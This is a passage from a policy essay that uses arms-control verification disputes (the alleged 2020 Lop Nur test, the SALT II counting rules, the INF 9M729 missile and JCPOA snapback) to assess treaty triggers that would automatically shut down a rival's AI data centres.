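On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also claimed that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its explosions. Liang describes this as the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the 1996 treaty. China has not ratified the treaty, but as a signatory it is supposed not to undermine the treaty's purpose.

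The CTBTO replied the same day. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) reported that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the day in question, and that more detailed analysis hadn't changed this.

On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion about 720 km away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*). He thought there was very little chance that it was anything else, because the data didn't fit an earthquake or mining blasts. He had also looked at other data, but that matters little to other governments if they can't examine it.

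That day Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so he said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence from the network's data alone. This doesn't contradict his first statement, because a nuclear test can produce a signal too weak to be recognized as a test.

A second tremor soon after an explosion can come from the collapse of the cavity the explosion created. But Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 60 km apart, much too far for a single cavity. With signals this weak, the estimated positions could be wrong by tens of kilometres, so the distance doesn't rule out a shared source, though it doesn't support Yeaw's case either.

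NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found a small signal from the region at the same time, though it couldn't fix the location precisely. Liang reports that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which fits an explosion. But natural earthquakes can look the same, especially when most of the evidence comes from one good station. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

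China called the accusation completely groundless and said that the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His announcement is not evidence of what happened at Lop Nur, but it gave other governments a reason to question Washington's impartiality.

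Other evidence is no more decisive. The think tank CSIS, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, found nothing in satellite images to support or disprove the claim. It also looked at a magnitude 4.1 earthquake that evening, but the earthquake was about 200 km from the site. Judging by the time, this is the event Kitov found in the international bulletin with a magnitude of 3.87. Kitov reprocessed three days of recordings from the wider region and found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred during the day, so they probably came from mining and other industry. Analysts would still have to check the events by hand.

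The size of the signal doesn't show whether the 2020 event was a nuclear test. China's ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), so even the weakest moved the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 event. If the formula for Kazakhstan also held for Lop Nur and for such a small explosion, the 2020 event's magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to about five tonnes of TNT. The Nevada formula gives about 36 tonnes. Both formulas come from much larger tests at other sites, so these are rough guesses.

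Decoupling widens the range much further. The 2012 National Academies report gave the largest recorded reduction in signal as a factor of 70, in salt, and the expected reduction in rock as a factor of 20 to 40. China's tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. A five-tonne signal could therefore come from a decoupled nuclear test of 100 to 200 tonnes, which is close to what DiNanno described. It could also come from a few tonnes of ordinary explosives or a small earthquake.

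The American explanation is physically possible, but it relies partly on the claim that China muffled the explosion. Muffling would explain why the signal is weak without showing that there was an explosion. The public evidence is consistent with a nuclear test but falls well short of proving one. An inspection soon after 22 June 2020 might have found radioactive gas or signs of a new cavity, but no inspectors could go because the treaty wasn't in force.

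If China had agreed in advance to lose some of its data centres for conducting a nuclear test, whether it lost them after this tremor would have depended almost entirely on who judged the evidence. The data centres would have kept running under a rule that required the international network to identify a nuclear explosion, and the United States would have called this a missed violation. If the rule had relied on US analysis instead, they would have been shut down more than five years after the tremor, and China would have called it a false alarm.

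Better measurements may narrow the disagreement. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test. The results should show how much that tunnel muffles a blast. To apply them to Lop Nur, American analysts would have to know how much the rock there differs, and China would have little reason to accept their conclusions unless it could take part in the measurements, as the Soviet Union did in 1988.

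## Missile treaties: simple counting rules and evidence that could not be shown

Rivals can avoid some arguments over evidence by agreeing in advance how to classify what they observe, even if the classification is sometimes wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in SALT II, a 1979 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. Under a later treaty on shorter-range missiles, the United States accused Russia of a violation but kept much of its evidence secret, and the two governments never agreed on what Russia had built.

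### Once MIRVed, all MIRVed

By the 1970s a single missile could carry several warheads, called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), and send each to a different target. SALT II limited how many launchers (silos and submarine tubes) each side could have for missiles with MIRVs. But some Soviet missile types had flown both with one warhead and with several, and outsiders could not tell which version was in a given silo. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, thought that the Soviet Union would probably refuse silo inspections and that the United States might too. Even if they had agreed, a single inspection would not have been enough, because the owner could add warheads after the inspectors left.

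The treaty counted missiles and launchers by type, regardless of what a particular silo held. According to the text in the State Department's *SALT II* (1979), missiles counted as MIRVed if they were of "types which have been flight-tested with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles", even if the same type had also flown with one warhead. Once a side had developed and tested a launcher for such missiles, every launcher of that type counted too, except those used for tests and training.

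Each side could watch the other's tests with its national technical means. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper prepared for a mock Senate hearing, describes how the United States did this. Infrared satellites detected the launch, radars in Alaska and on Pacific islands tracked the flight, and ships near the target area observed the warheads coming down. A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a "bus", which changes course before releasing each one, so radars could also estimate the number of warheads from the bus's movements. The treaty limited how many of these manoeuvres a missile could make in a test, whether or not it released anything, so that a state could not practise releasing ten warheads while dropping only six.

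After that, each side mostly had to count silos and submarines, which satellites could photograph.

The rule would miss a state that secretly put MIRVs on a missile it had never tested with them. But Harold Brown, the US Defense Secretary, told the Senate that a weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before it was reliable, so the state would be relying on warheads that might not work. The Mershon Center paper also calculates the chance of secretly introducing an entirely new weapon. If the United States had an even chance of noticing each of four stages (development, testing, production and deployment), the weapon would escape notice at all four about 6 per cent of the time. That assumes the four chances are independent, and the true figure could be higher, because a state that hides one stage well may be good at hiding the others. The counting rule works because building a MIRVed missile involves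 testing, which is hard to hide, and developers of AI systems may not have to do anything that is as hard to hide.

### Counting 180 doubtful silos

The hardest case was two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In 1976 they had 180 launchers, all of the type that American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19, according to Iklé's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. Some held SS-19s and others held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but American intelligence had no hard evidence of the mix. Soviet negotiators said that most of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs, and they wanted to treat the two fields as a special case.

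The Soviets gave way a year later. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting in September 1977 at which the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Carter that the problem was "artificially contrived". Gromyko insisted that the United States could tell the launchers apart by features visible from outside. Without conceding this, he agreed to count all 180, noting that Carter had promised no separate limit on how many of the heaviest Soviet missiles could have MIRVs.

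SALT II allowed each side 820 launchers for land-based MIRVed missiles. In declarations reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), the Soviet Union reported 608 on the day of signing, which left room for 212 more. The treaty required the 608 to include all 180 launchers at the two fields. If more than half of those 180 still held missiles without MIRVs, the rule counted at least 91 launchers as MIRVed when they were not. An accurate count would have been at most 517, leaving room for at least 303 more.

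So the Soviet Union accepted a rule that might take 91 launchers or more out of its allowance. It could tolerate this because it knew in advance which way the errors would go and roughly how large they would be, and it could avoid further errors by not testing a new type with MIRVs. An error also only used up allowance that it didn't yet need. Losing military data centres to a false alarm would harm a state far more.

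The rule also became more expensive when the limits got tighter. In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed allowing each side only 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles. Lowenthal worked out what would happen if every missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its type had been tested with:

| Missile | Launchers | Warheads reportedly deployed (or planned) | Warheads under the strict rule |
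|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 550 | 1,650 | 3,850 |
| SS-18 (Soviet) | 308 | 2,108 | 4,312 |

Either type alone would have exceeded the limit. Both sides would have had to scrap many missiles and would have had reason to load the rest with as many warheads as possible, since each already counted as full. Lowenthal also worried that a first strike would be more tempting if there were fewer missiles to hit. The START treaty of 1991 instead used agreed numbers closer to what each missile carried, and let inspectors check some of them.

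### When a threshold needs secret measurements

Another SALT II rule, which looked just as simple, allowed each side to introduce one new type of land-based long-range missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of its payload).

But throw-weight is much harder to observe than the release of several warheads. American analysts relied heavily on telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends to its engineers during a test. The Soviet Union encrypted some of its telemetry. SALT II banned this only when it impeded verification, so to prove a breach, the United States would have had to explain which signals it intercepted and what it learned from them.

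In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating SALT II by testing a second new type of missile, the SS-25. The Soviet government replied that the SS-25 was a modernized version of an older missile. The two sides had a joint body for such complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission, but Lowenthal stresses that it negotiated over disputes rather than ruling on them. The treaty never took effect. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the United States didn't ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, though both governments said they would observe its terms. Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations.

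### One missile or two

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) quotes an American finding that once a missile met the definition, the treaty prohibited every missile of that type and every launcher of a type used or tested to fire it.

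The INF Treaty made an exception for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, which a state could test from a fixed launcher on land. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (November 2018) sets out the US allegation that Russia used this exception to hide a banned missile, the 9M729. According to Coats, Russia first fired the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from a vehicle.

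Either kind of test could have been legal by itself. To prove a violation, the United States had to show that both kinds used the same missile and that Russia intended to base it on land. Russia was also developing similar, permitted missiles at the same test site, and Coats thought this was meant as cover. Matching two small missiles seen on different days probably requires very detailed images, intercepted signals or a source inside the programme, and governments are especially reluctant to reveal any of these.

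Gromyko had raised a similar worry about American missiles in 1977. Carter told him that the United States had fired the same type of cruise missile from land, sea and air. Gromyko answered that a state could test a missile only from aircraft and still quickly mass-produce it for use on land.

The INF Treaty might have avoided much of the later argument with a cruder rule that counted any cruise missile fired more than 500 km from any launcher on land as ground-launched. On Coats's account, the 9M729 would have counted from its first long flight, and nobody would have needed to show that it was the same missile as the one on the vehicle. The rule would have misclassified some weapons, as SALT II's rules did, and both navies would have had to test their long-range cruise missiles at sea.

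A more patient violator could have evaded even the cruder rule by keeping every test flight below 500 km. The Mershon Center paper warned in 1979 that armed forces don't need to test a cruise missile to anywhere near its full range before relying on it.

### From accusation to withdrawal

The United States raised its concerns with Russia privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but didn't release the missile's name until late 2017. In the meantime it gave Russia some details. The 2018 edition of the Congressional Research Service report lists the internal name of the launcher's chassis, the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. By sharing these, the United States could tell Russia what it believed without revealing how it knew.

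According to Coats, Russia did not admit that the missile existed until the United States published its name. Russia then claimed that the missile's range was legal, but still refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that this roundabout test programme may partly explain why the Obama administration hadn't published a "smoking gun", since no single photograph would have shown the violation.

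By the time Coats described the tests in public, Donald Trump had announced that the United States would leave the treaty. On 4 December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers declared that the 9M729 violated the treaty, and the United States gave Russia sixty days to comply.

Russia responded on 23 January 2019 by showing foreign military attachés and journalists a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow. Its officers said that the 9M729 could fly no more than 480 km, slightly less than an older missile, because it had a heavier warhead. The United States did not attend and argued that a static display couldn't establish the missile's range. This was correct, particularly as the visitors saw only the canister, not the missile. Inspectors could have estimated the range well by measuring the fuel tank and engine, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

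The United States suspended its obligations in February, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Russia lost the benefit of American restraint but could now deploy the missile openly. Coats had said that Russia probably wanted to escape the treaty's limits, so ending the treaty was a weak penalty.

### Why the accuser keeps its evidence secret

Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. If the evidence included an intercepted phone call, Russia could change its phones, and if it came from an engineer at the design bureau, Russia could arrest him. The United States would then be less able to detect the next violation, which might be worse.

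Russia's leaders knew what they had built, so they didn't need to see the evidence if the accusation was right, as it probably was. But a rule also has to work for an innocent state, which needs to see the evidence to find the mistake. When the United States overestimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s, independent seismologists could point out the error because they had their own seismic data. They couldn't have checked a claim based on a secret intercept in the same way.

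An automatic trigger makes secrecy much harder to accept. Suppose A agrees to lose its data centres whenever B's intelligence service reports a violation, and has no right to examine the report. If A thought there was a 10 per cent chance that B would invent a violation at some point, even a trigger that caught every real violation would fall short of the eleven-to-one ratio in the earlier extension of Patell and Guest's model. No penalty would then work.

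Promising to show A the evidence afterwards wouldn't help much, because the data centres would already be off. Showing it beforehand would give A time to object, but also time to finish its attack, and it would expose B's source. The two states could instead base the trigger only on data from sensors that both can inspect, like the shared recordings from the nuclear test-ban network. B would then have to accept that some violations it knew about would go unpunished.

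Governments don't need such strict proof for ordinary diplomacy. The Mershon Center paper argues that the United States could act on a well-founded suspicion, since no impartial judge had power over the two countries. It could ask questions, demand a correction or threaten to stop complying itself. Unlike an automatic penalty, each of these responses leaves the other side room to explain.

### What the classified briefings achieved

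Secret evidence can still persuade people who are allowed to see it. In July 2018 NATO's leaders called a Russian violation only "the most plausible assessment". AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018) reported that Coats would meet the alliance's defence and intelligence officials in Brussels that November, and a week after the report NATO stated the violation as fact. The Dutch government also told its parliament that it had confirmed the missile's existence from its own sources. Several of these governments were unhappy about losing the treaty and had reason to look for weaknesses in the American case, so their agreement is good evidence that the case was strong.

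NATO's position didn't settle the matter with Russia, which had seen none of the secret material and had no reason to treat NATO as neutral. Allies can share secrets because they expect to stay on the same side and have arrangements for protecting each other's sources. The United States couldn't give Russia the same briefing because doing so would have alerted the people it was spying on.

Russia made accusations of its own, which Coats called false. It claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the United States denied. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family. The launch made the Russian complaint harder to dismiss, though it didn't prove that the launchers in Romania had broken the treaty. If each government's own finding had triggered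 an automatic penalty, both would have been penalised. If the rule had instead required allies to agree, NATO would have decided when to disable Russia's weapons, and Russia would hardly have signed.

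## The UN sanctions on Iran that returned automatically, and the dispute over whether they did

In July 2015 Iran agreed to a deal under which a rival's own finding could trigger a penalty. The deal, known as the JCPOA (Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action), was with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the UN Security Council agreed to lift sanctions it had imposed since 2006. But if one of the other governments later decided that Iran was breaking the deal, it could start a process that would restore the sanctions after 30 days unless the Council voted to stop it. Diplomats call this "snapback", and Patell and Guest cite it as a structural precedent for automatic degradation.

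### A thirty-day clock

The rules are in Security Council resolution 2231, which all fifteen members supported. Paragraphs 11 and 12, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), work as follows:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of someone's commitments.
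2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president has to propose one.
3. The Council has to vote on it within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the Council doesn't adopt it, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The trigger for this penalty is one government's stated belief, which is looser than the evidentiary signal Patell and Guest describe. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reports on what Iran does, but a state can give notice without an IAEA finding. The resolution also doesn't define "significant". The negotiators avoided having to agree on what the evidence should be by letting each participant judge it alone.

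Iran had some protection against a hasty notice. Security Council Report (2025), a research group that follows the Council, explains that under the deal's own dispute procedure, a complaint goes to a Joint Commission of the participants. The procedure allows up to 35 days to resolve the complaint and can involve foreign ministers and an advisory board. The state that gave the notice can also stop the sanctions from returning by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved. If the sanctions do return, they don't apply retroactively to contracts companies had already signed, provided the business was consistent with the deal and the resolutions.

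The penalty, however, could fall only on Iran. Any participant could complain about any other, so Iran could have given notice in 2018 that the United States had broken its promises. But if the Council had then failed to adopt a resolution, the sanctions on Iran would have returned. Iran's only practical remedy was to stop keeping its own promises, and paragraph 13 records its warning that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds for doing so.

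### Turning the veto round

New UN sanctions, like findings of aggression, need nine votes in the Council and no veto. In 2015 the United States and its allies feared that once the Council had lifted the sanctions on Iran, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231 therefore has the Council vote on whether to continue the relief, so a veto brings the sanctions back. The United States, Britain or France could give notice and then veto the relief, even if the other fourteen members wanted it to continue. (The 1924 Geneva Protocol had protected its presumption of aggression in a similar way.) Germany has no veto, so after giving notice it would have needed a permanent member to veto the relief or at least seven members not to vote for it.

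A reversed default could also work against a permanent member. Suppose the United States promised China not to strike first, under a clause like this one. China could give notice and then veto any resolution that would spare the United States the penalty. The United States could not veto the penalty itself, because it would take effect without a vote.

But the United States would then be in Iran's position. If any one of several rivals can set off the penalty alone, a violation they care about is unlikely to go unpunished, but there is no protection against a notice given in bad faith. Iran could tolerate this more easily because it risked only the return of sanctions it was already living under.

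In *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, which sets out Russia's legal position, Polyanskiy (2025) argues that Iran's acceptance of snapback showed it did not intend to break its commitments. Patell and Guest's model gives a reason to doubt this, because a state that planned to cheat might accept the same penalty to avoid something worse. Iran wanted sanctions relief whether or not it planned to cheat.

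### 2020: a notice from a state that had left

The United States left the deal in May 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, and restored its own sanctions. Two years later it tried to use snapback. A UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October 2020, and on 14 August the Council rejected an American proposal to extend it. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. Six days later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

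The American case relied on paragraph 10 of the resolution, which lists the United States among the "JCPOA participants". The Council had never amended the list, so American lawyers argued that their country could still give notice. Most other governments replied that a state that had publicly left the deal was no longer a participant. The White House's own order of May 2018 had "Ceasing U.S. Participation" in its title, which made the withdrawal hard to deny.

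Thirteen of the fifteen Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected the notice. Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, declined to take the process further, as did Niger, which held it in September. When the 30 days were up, the United States announced that the sanctions were back. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Council that he couldn't act because it was uncertain whether the process had started. Almost every government carried on as before, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

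The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) later wrote that the Council had "confirmed" in 2020 that the United States lacked standing. That overstates what happened, because the Council never voted on the question. The notice failed because the people responsible for minor administrative steps didn't take them, and most governments thought they were right not to.

A machine programmed with the list in paragraph 10 would have produced the opposite result. It would have accepted the American notice and restored the sanctions, which thirteen Council members would have called a false alarm. The designers could program the machine to remove from the list any state that leaves the deal, but then somebody has to decide when a state has left. That is easy if the state announces its departure and much harder if a rival accuses it of having effectively left.

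### The notice of August 2025

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025) gives the Council a notice from the British, French and German foreign ministers that lists the excesses, using figures from IAEA reports. The first excesses were small. In November 2019 Iran had 372 kg of enriched uranium, against a limit of 300 kg, and had enriched it to 4.5 per cent, against a limit of 3.67. A few months later it had 132.7 tonnes of heavy water, against a limit of 130.

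By May 2025 Iran's uranium stockpile was 8,413 kg, about 28 times the limit. It included 409 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Those 409 kg were more than nine times the amount that, by the IAEA's definition, might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive.

A trigger tied to the 300 kg limit would have restored the sanctions in 2019 because Iran was 72 kg over. The three European governments waited almost six years because they were trying to save the deal, and restoring every sanction at once would probably have ended it. Iran could therefore go well beyond the limits without incurring the penalty. An automatic trigger would have prevented that, but it would have imposed the same penalty for 72 kg as for eight tonnes unless the negotiators had also agreed on smaller penalties for smaller violations.

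Under paragraph 8, the resolution and its snapback clause would expire on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to give notice by mid-September for the process to finish in time. According to another briefing by Security Council Report (2025), they also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. They had reason to worry, since Indonesia's refusal in 2020 had shown how much an unwilling president could help opponents of snapback.

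Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. In July the Europeans offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about the stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Iran didn't take up the offer.

On 28 August the three European states gave notice, "each acting individually" as participants in the deal. They probably chose this wording so that if one of them was disqualified, the other two notices would still stand. They also repeated their offer of a postponement, hoping to use the 30 days to bargain. Iran reached a new agreement with the IAEA in September, which several Council members welcomed, but the Europeans wanted more.

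*UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that South Korea proposed the resolution to continue relief as the Council's president. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against it, and South Korea and Guyana abstained. A week later, China and Russia's *Draft resolution* (2025), which would have moved the expiry date to 18 April 2026, failed by the same margin. The deadline passed at midnight GMT, when it was still 8 p.m. on 27 September in New York, so some accounts date the sanctions' return to the 27th and others to the 28th.

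The relief resolution fell five votes short, so no one had to veto it. The reversed default still decided the outcome, because under the usual rule Russia or China would have vetoed the sanctions, even though the nine members who voted against relief would have been just enough to impose them.

Both sides later claimed that the vote supported them. The *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) from Britain, France and Germany (the E3) argues that a majority had judged Iran's behaviour a threat that required sanctions. Iran's Foreign Ministry said the same votes proved that the Council had no consensus on whether the notice was valid. Neither interpretation matters under paragraph 12, because the sanctions return if the Council hasn't adopted a resolution to continue the relief.

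### Was the notice valid?

Iran's representative told the Council that his country hadn't breached the deal. But the legal argument was about whether the three European governments had the right to start the countdown to restoring sanctions, and hardly about the IAEA's measurements. Polyanskiy's letter contains the fullest argument that they had no such right.

He argues that a state has to complete the deal's dispute procedure before it can notify the Council, and that the Europeans never did. In his view, the procedure couldn't start until the participants fixed its gaps by consensus. The rules didn't specify, for example, how to start it, when the countdown began, or whether the days were calendar or working days. Russia had been more confident ten years earlier, when its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that the deal had reliable filters for resolving disagreements.

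The Europeans answer that they began the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, and that the EU official who coordinated the deal acknowledged this the same day. The participants then agreed to extend the deadlines, and ministers met that December. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that the British representative went further and argued that paragraph 11 requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance.

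The Europeans have the stronger argument. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure. Even if the procedure is compulsory, Polyanskiy accepts that any participant can refer a complaint to it, and that the complaint can go to the Council if the outcome doesn't satisfy the complainant. If starting the procedure required consensus, Iran could block it, and there would have been little point in reversing the veto. But the Europeans left themselves open to criticism by letting the procedure turn into general negotiations without formally finishing it.

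Russia, China and Iran also claim that the Europeans had lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves. Under the deal's timetable, the European Union should have lifted further sanctions on 18 October 2023, but it didn't. Polyanskiy cites a principle of international law that a state can't claim rights under an agreement while failing to meet its own obligations. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, argued in July 2025 that the three European governments had forfeited their status as participants in the deal.

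The Europeans had made a similar objection to the United States in 2020, but the United States had announced that it was leaving the deal. The Europeans never left, and Iran and Russia kept meeting them as fellow participants. If a state lost its right to give notice whenever it was accused of a breach, an accused state could disable the trigger by accusing its accusers before they gave notice.

The third argument is about fairness, and Iran's case is stronger here. Iran kept to the limits for a year after the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions, and the Europeans failed to make up for the trade that Iran lost. Polyanskiy calls Iran's later enrichment a lawful "remedial measure", because the deal lets a participant stop meeting its commitments if a complaint remains unresolved. He also claims that Iran had first exhausted the dispute procedure. That seems inconsistent with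 his claim that nobody could start the procedure, and the Europeans say their own 2020 complaint was the first that anyone had referred to it.

Even if Iran's response was lawful, that did not by itself prevent the Europeans from giving notice, because they only had to believe that the non-performance was significant. The resolution had no way of weighing an American breach against an Iranian one, and it provided a penalty only for Iran. Many governments could therefore accept that the notice followed the rules and still think the result unjust.

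The two sides also disagree about whether the resolution is still in force. Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, declared on behalf of China, Iran and Russia that all its provisions had expired that day under paragraph 8. But under paragraph 9 the resolution doesn't expire in this way if the old sanctions have returned. So each side's view of what happened on 18 October depends on its view of the notice in August. The resolution doesn't name a court or other body to settle the question.

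### Sanctions without a working committee

The UN Secretariat stayed out of the dispute in 2020, but in 2025 it notified every member state that the sanctions were back and put the lists of sanctioned people and companies online again. Iran argued that the Secretariat had no power to do this because only the Security Council could decide. But if the Secretariat had left the lists offline, it would in effect have accepted the Russian and Iranian position.

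The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and require other states to stop arms sales, block missile technology and freeze certain assets. A committee of all fifteen Council members is supposed to oversee these measures, with help from a panel of independent experts. The automatic clause formally revived both bodies but couldn't make Russia and China cooperate with them.

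In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, called a meeting about the committee's work. Russia and China objected that the sanctions didn't exist. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, the Council voted 11 to 2 to go ahead, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The vote was procedural, so Russia and China couldn't veto it. The committee still had no chair, and Pakistan's representative said the dispute was also delaying the appointment of chairs for the Council's other committees.

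The National reports that six months later the committee still had no chair and could not work, and that China and Russia had rejected all eight experts whom the Secretariat proposed in April. The United States then asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension on 17 September.

| Date | What the Council voted on | For | Against | Abstained | Effect of the veto |
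|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continuing the sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Would have helped restore the sanctions, but nobody needed it |
| 26 September 2025 | Postponing the expiry date by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Would have blocked the delay, but nobody needed it |
| March 2026 | Holding a meeting on the committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | None, because the vote was procedural |
| 17 September 2026 | Extending the expert panel's mandate | 11 | 2 | 2 | Blocked the extension |

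The last row shows the limit of what the negotiators achieved in 2015. They arranged for the sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted otherwise, but monitoring the sanctions still required yearly decisions, so any permanent member could veto the renewal of the panel's mandate.

Britain's ambassador insisted that the veto didn't affect the sanctions, which remained binding on every UN member. Legally, that follows if the notice was valid. In practice, monitoring matters most for the countries that deny the notice was valid, since a European bank that freezes Iranian assets doesn't need an expert panel to make it comply. The American representative argued that the panel would have exposed prohibited military cooperation between Iran and its partners, and Britain has accused Russia of using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine.

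Countries can get round the veto by monitoring sanctions themselves, as a group of them did for North Korea after Russia ended UN monitoring there in 2024. France, Germany, Britain and the United States could do the same for Iran, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. Their team could publish good evidence, but Russia and China would see it as coming from their opponents, as Russia did with NATO's finding about the 9M729 missile.

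The return of the sanctions didn't restore the limits on Iran's nuclear programme either. By September 2026 a war in Iran had lasted more than six months, and inspectors still couldn't verify the uranium stockpile. It would be unfair to blame snapback for the war, or for the inspectors' loss of access, which began before the Europeans gave notice. But the penalty was meant to make Iran keep its promises, and it took effect after Iran had stopped keeping most of them.

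Polyanskiy's complaint about how long the sanctions will last is fair, because Resolution 2231 has no procedure for lifting them a second time. The United States replied in 2025 that diplomacy could still remove them. That is true, but it would take a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. The reversal that made the sanctions easy to restore therefore also made them hard to lift, even if Iran complied fully.

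### Where the comparison with a switch breaks down

The thirty-day period ran without the consent of Iran, Russia or China, but the other steps depended on people. A government had to give notice, the Council's president had to propose a resolution, the Secretariat had to restore the sanctions lists, and banks, ports and customs officers around the world had to act on them. In 2020 the president and the Secretariat did not take their steps, and the sanctions stayed off. In 2025 they did, and the sanctions returned wherever governments accepted that the Europeans had validly started the thirty-day period.

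A physical switch cuts the power to A's data centres when a valid code reaches them, whether or not A or anyone else accepts that B had the right to send it. For B, this is much better than sanctions that A's friends can ignore. But in 2020 governments stopped a penalty that most of them thought invalid by not carrying it out. With a switch, they would have had to argue about whether the penalty was valid after the power was already off.

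The improvement may not last long, though. Iran can't lift the sanctions on itself, because other countries enforce them. But A's data centres are on its own territory, so if A decided the shutdown was invalid, its engineers could run a new cable around the switch, and B would have to persuade or force them to stop. A switch that only locks A's assets would therefore soon depend on A's acceptance too, unless inspectors or soldiers from elsewhere guarded it. A switch that destroys the assets would avoid this problem, but the damage from a false alarm would be irreversible.

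The two cases also differ in speed. Uranium accumulates over months, so negotiators could allow 35 days for the dispute procedure and 30 more for the Council, and let the accuser withdraw its notice at any point. A first strike with advanced AI might be over before the first meeting of a dispute procedure like this one.

A and B could still copy the reversed default with a much shorter deadline. The power might go off after an hour unless a panel that included B agreed to keep it on. Even an overwhelmingly strong A couldn't stop the shutoff through the panel without B's agreement. But A would then be relying on B to admit within the hour that no attack had taken place, and B might prefer to say nothing and let the data centres lose power.

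A and B would also need to agree in advance on who can start the countdown to the penalty, and what would end that right. Resolution 2231 listed the participants in the Iran deal but didn't say how a state would stop being one. The United States relied on the list to claim this right in 2020, after it had left the deal, and in 2025 Iran tried to disqualify three countries that had stayed.

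## Mines that must disable themselves under treaty

A sea mine can disable itself when its cable breaks, without anyone giving notice or voting. Treaties have required mines to disable themselves at least twice, for sea mines in 1907 and for landmines in 1996.

### Sea mines and the one-hour limit

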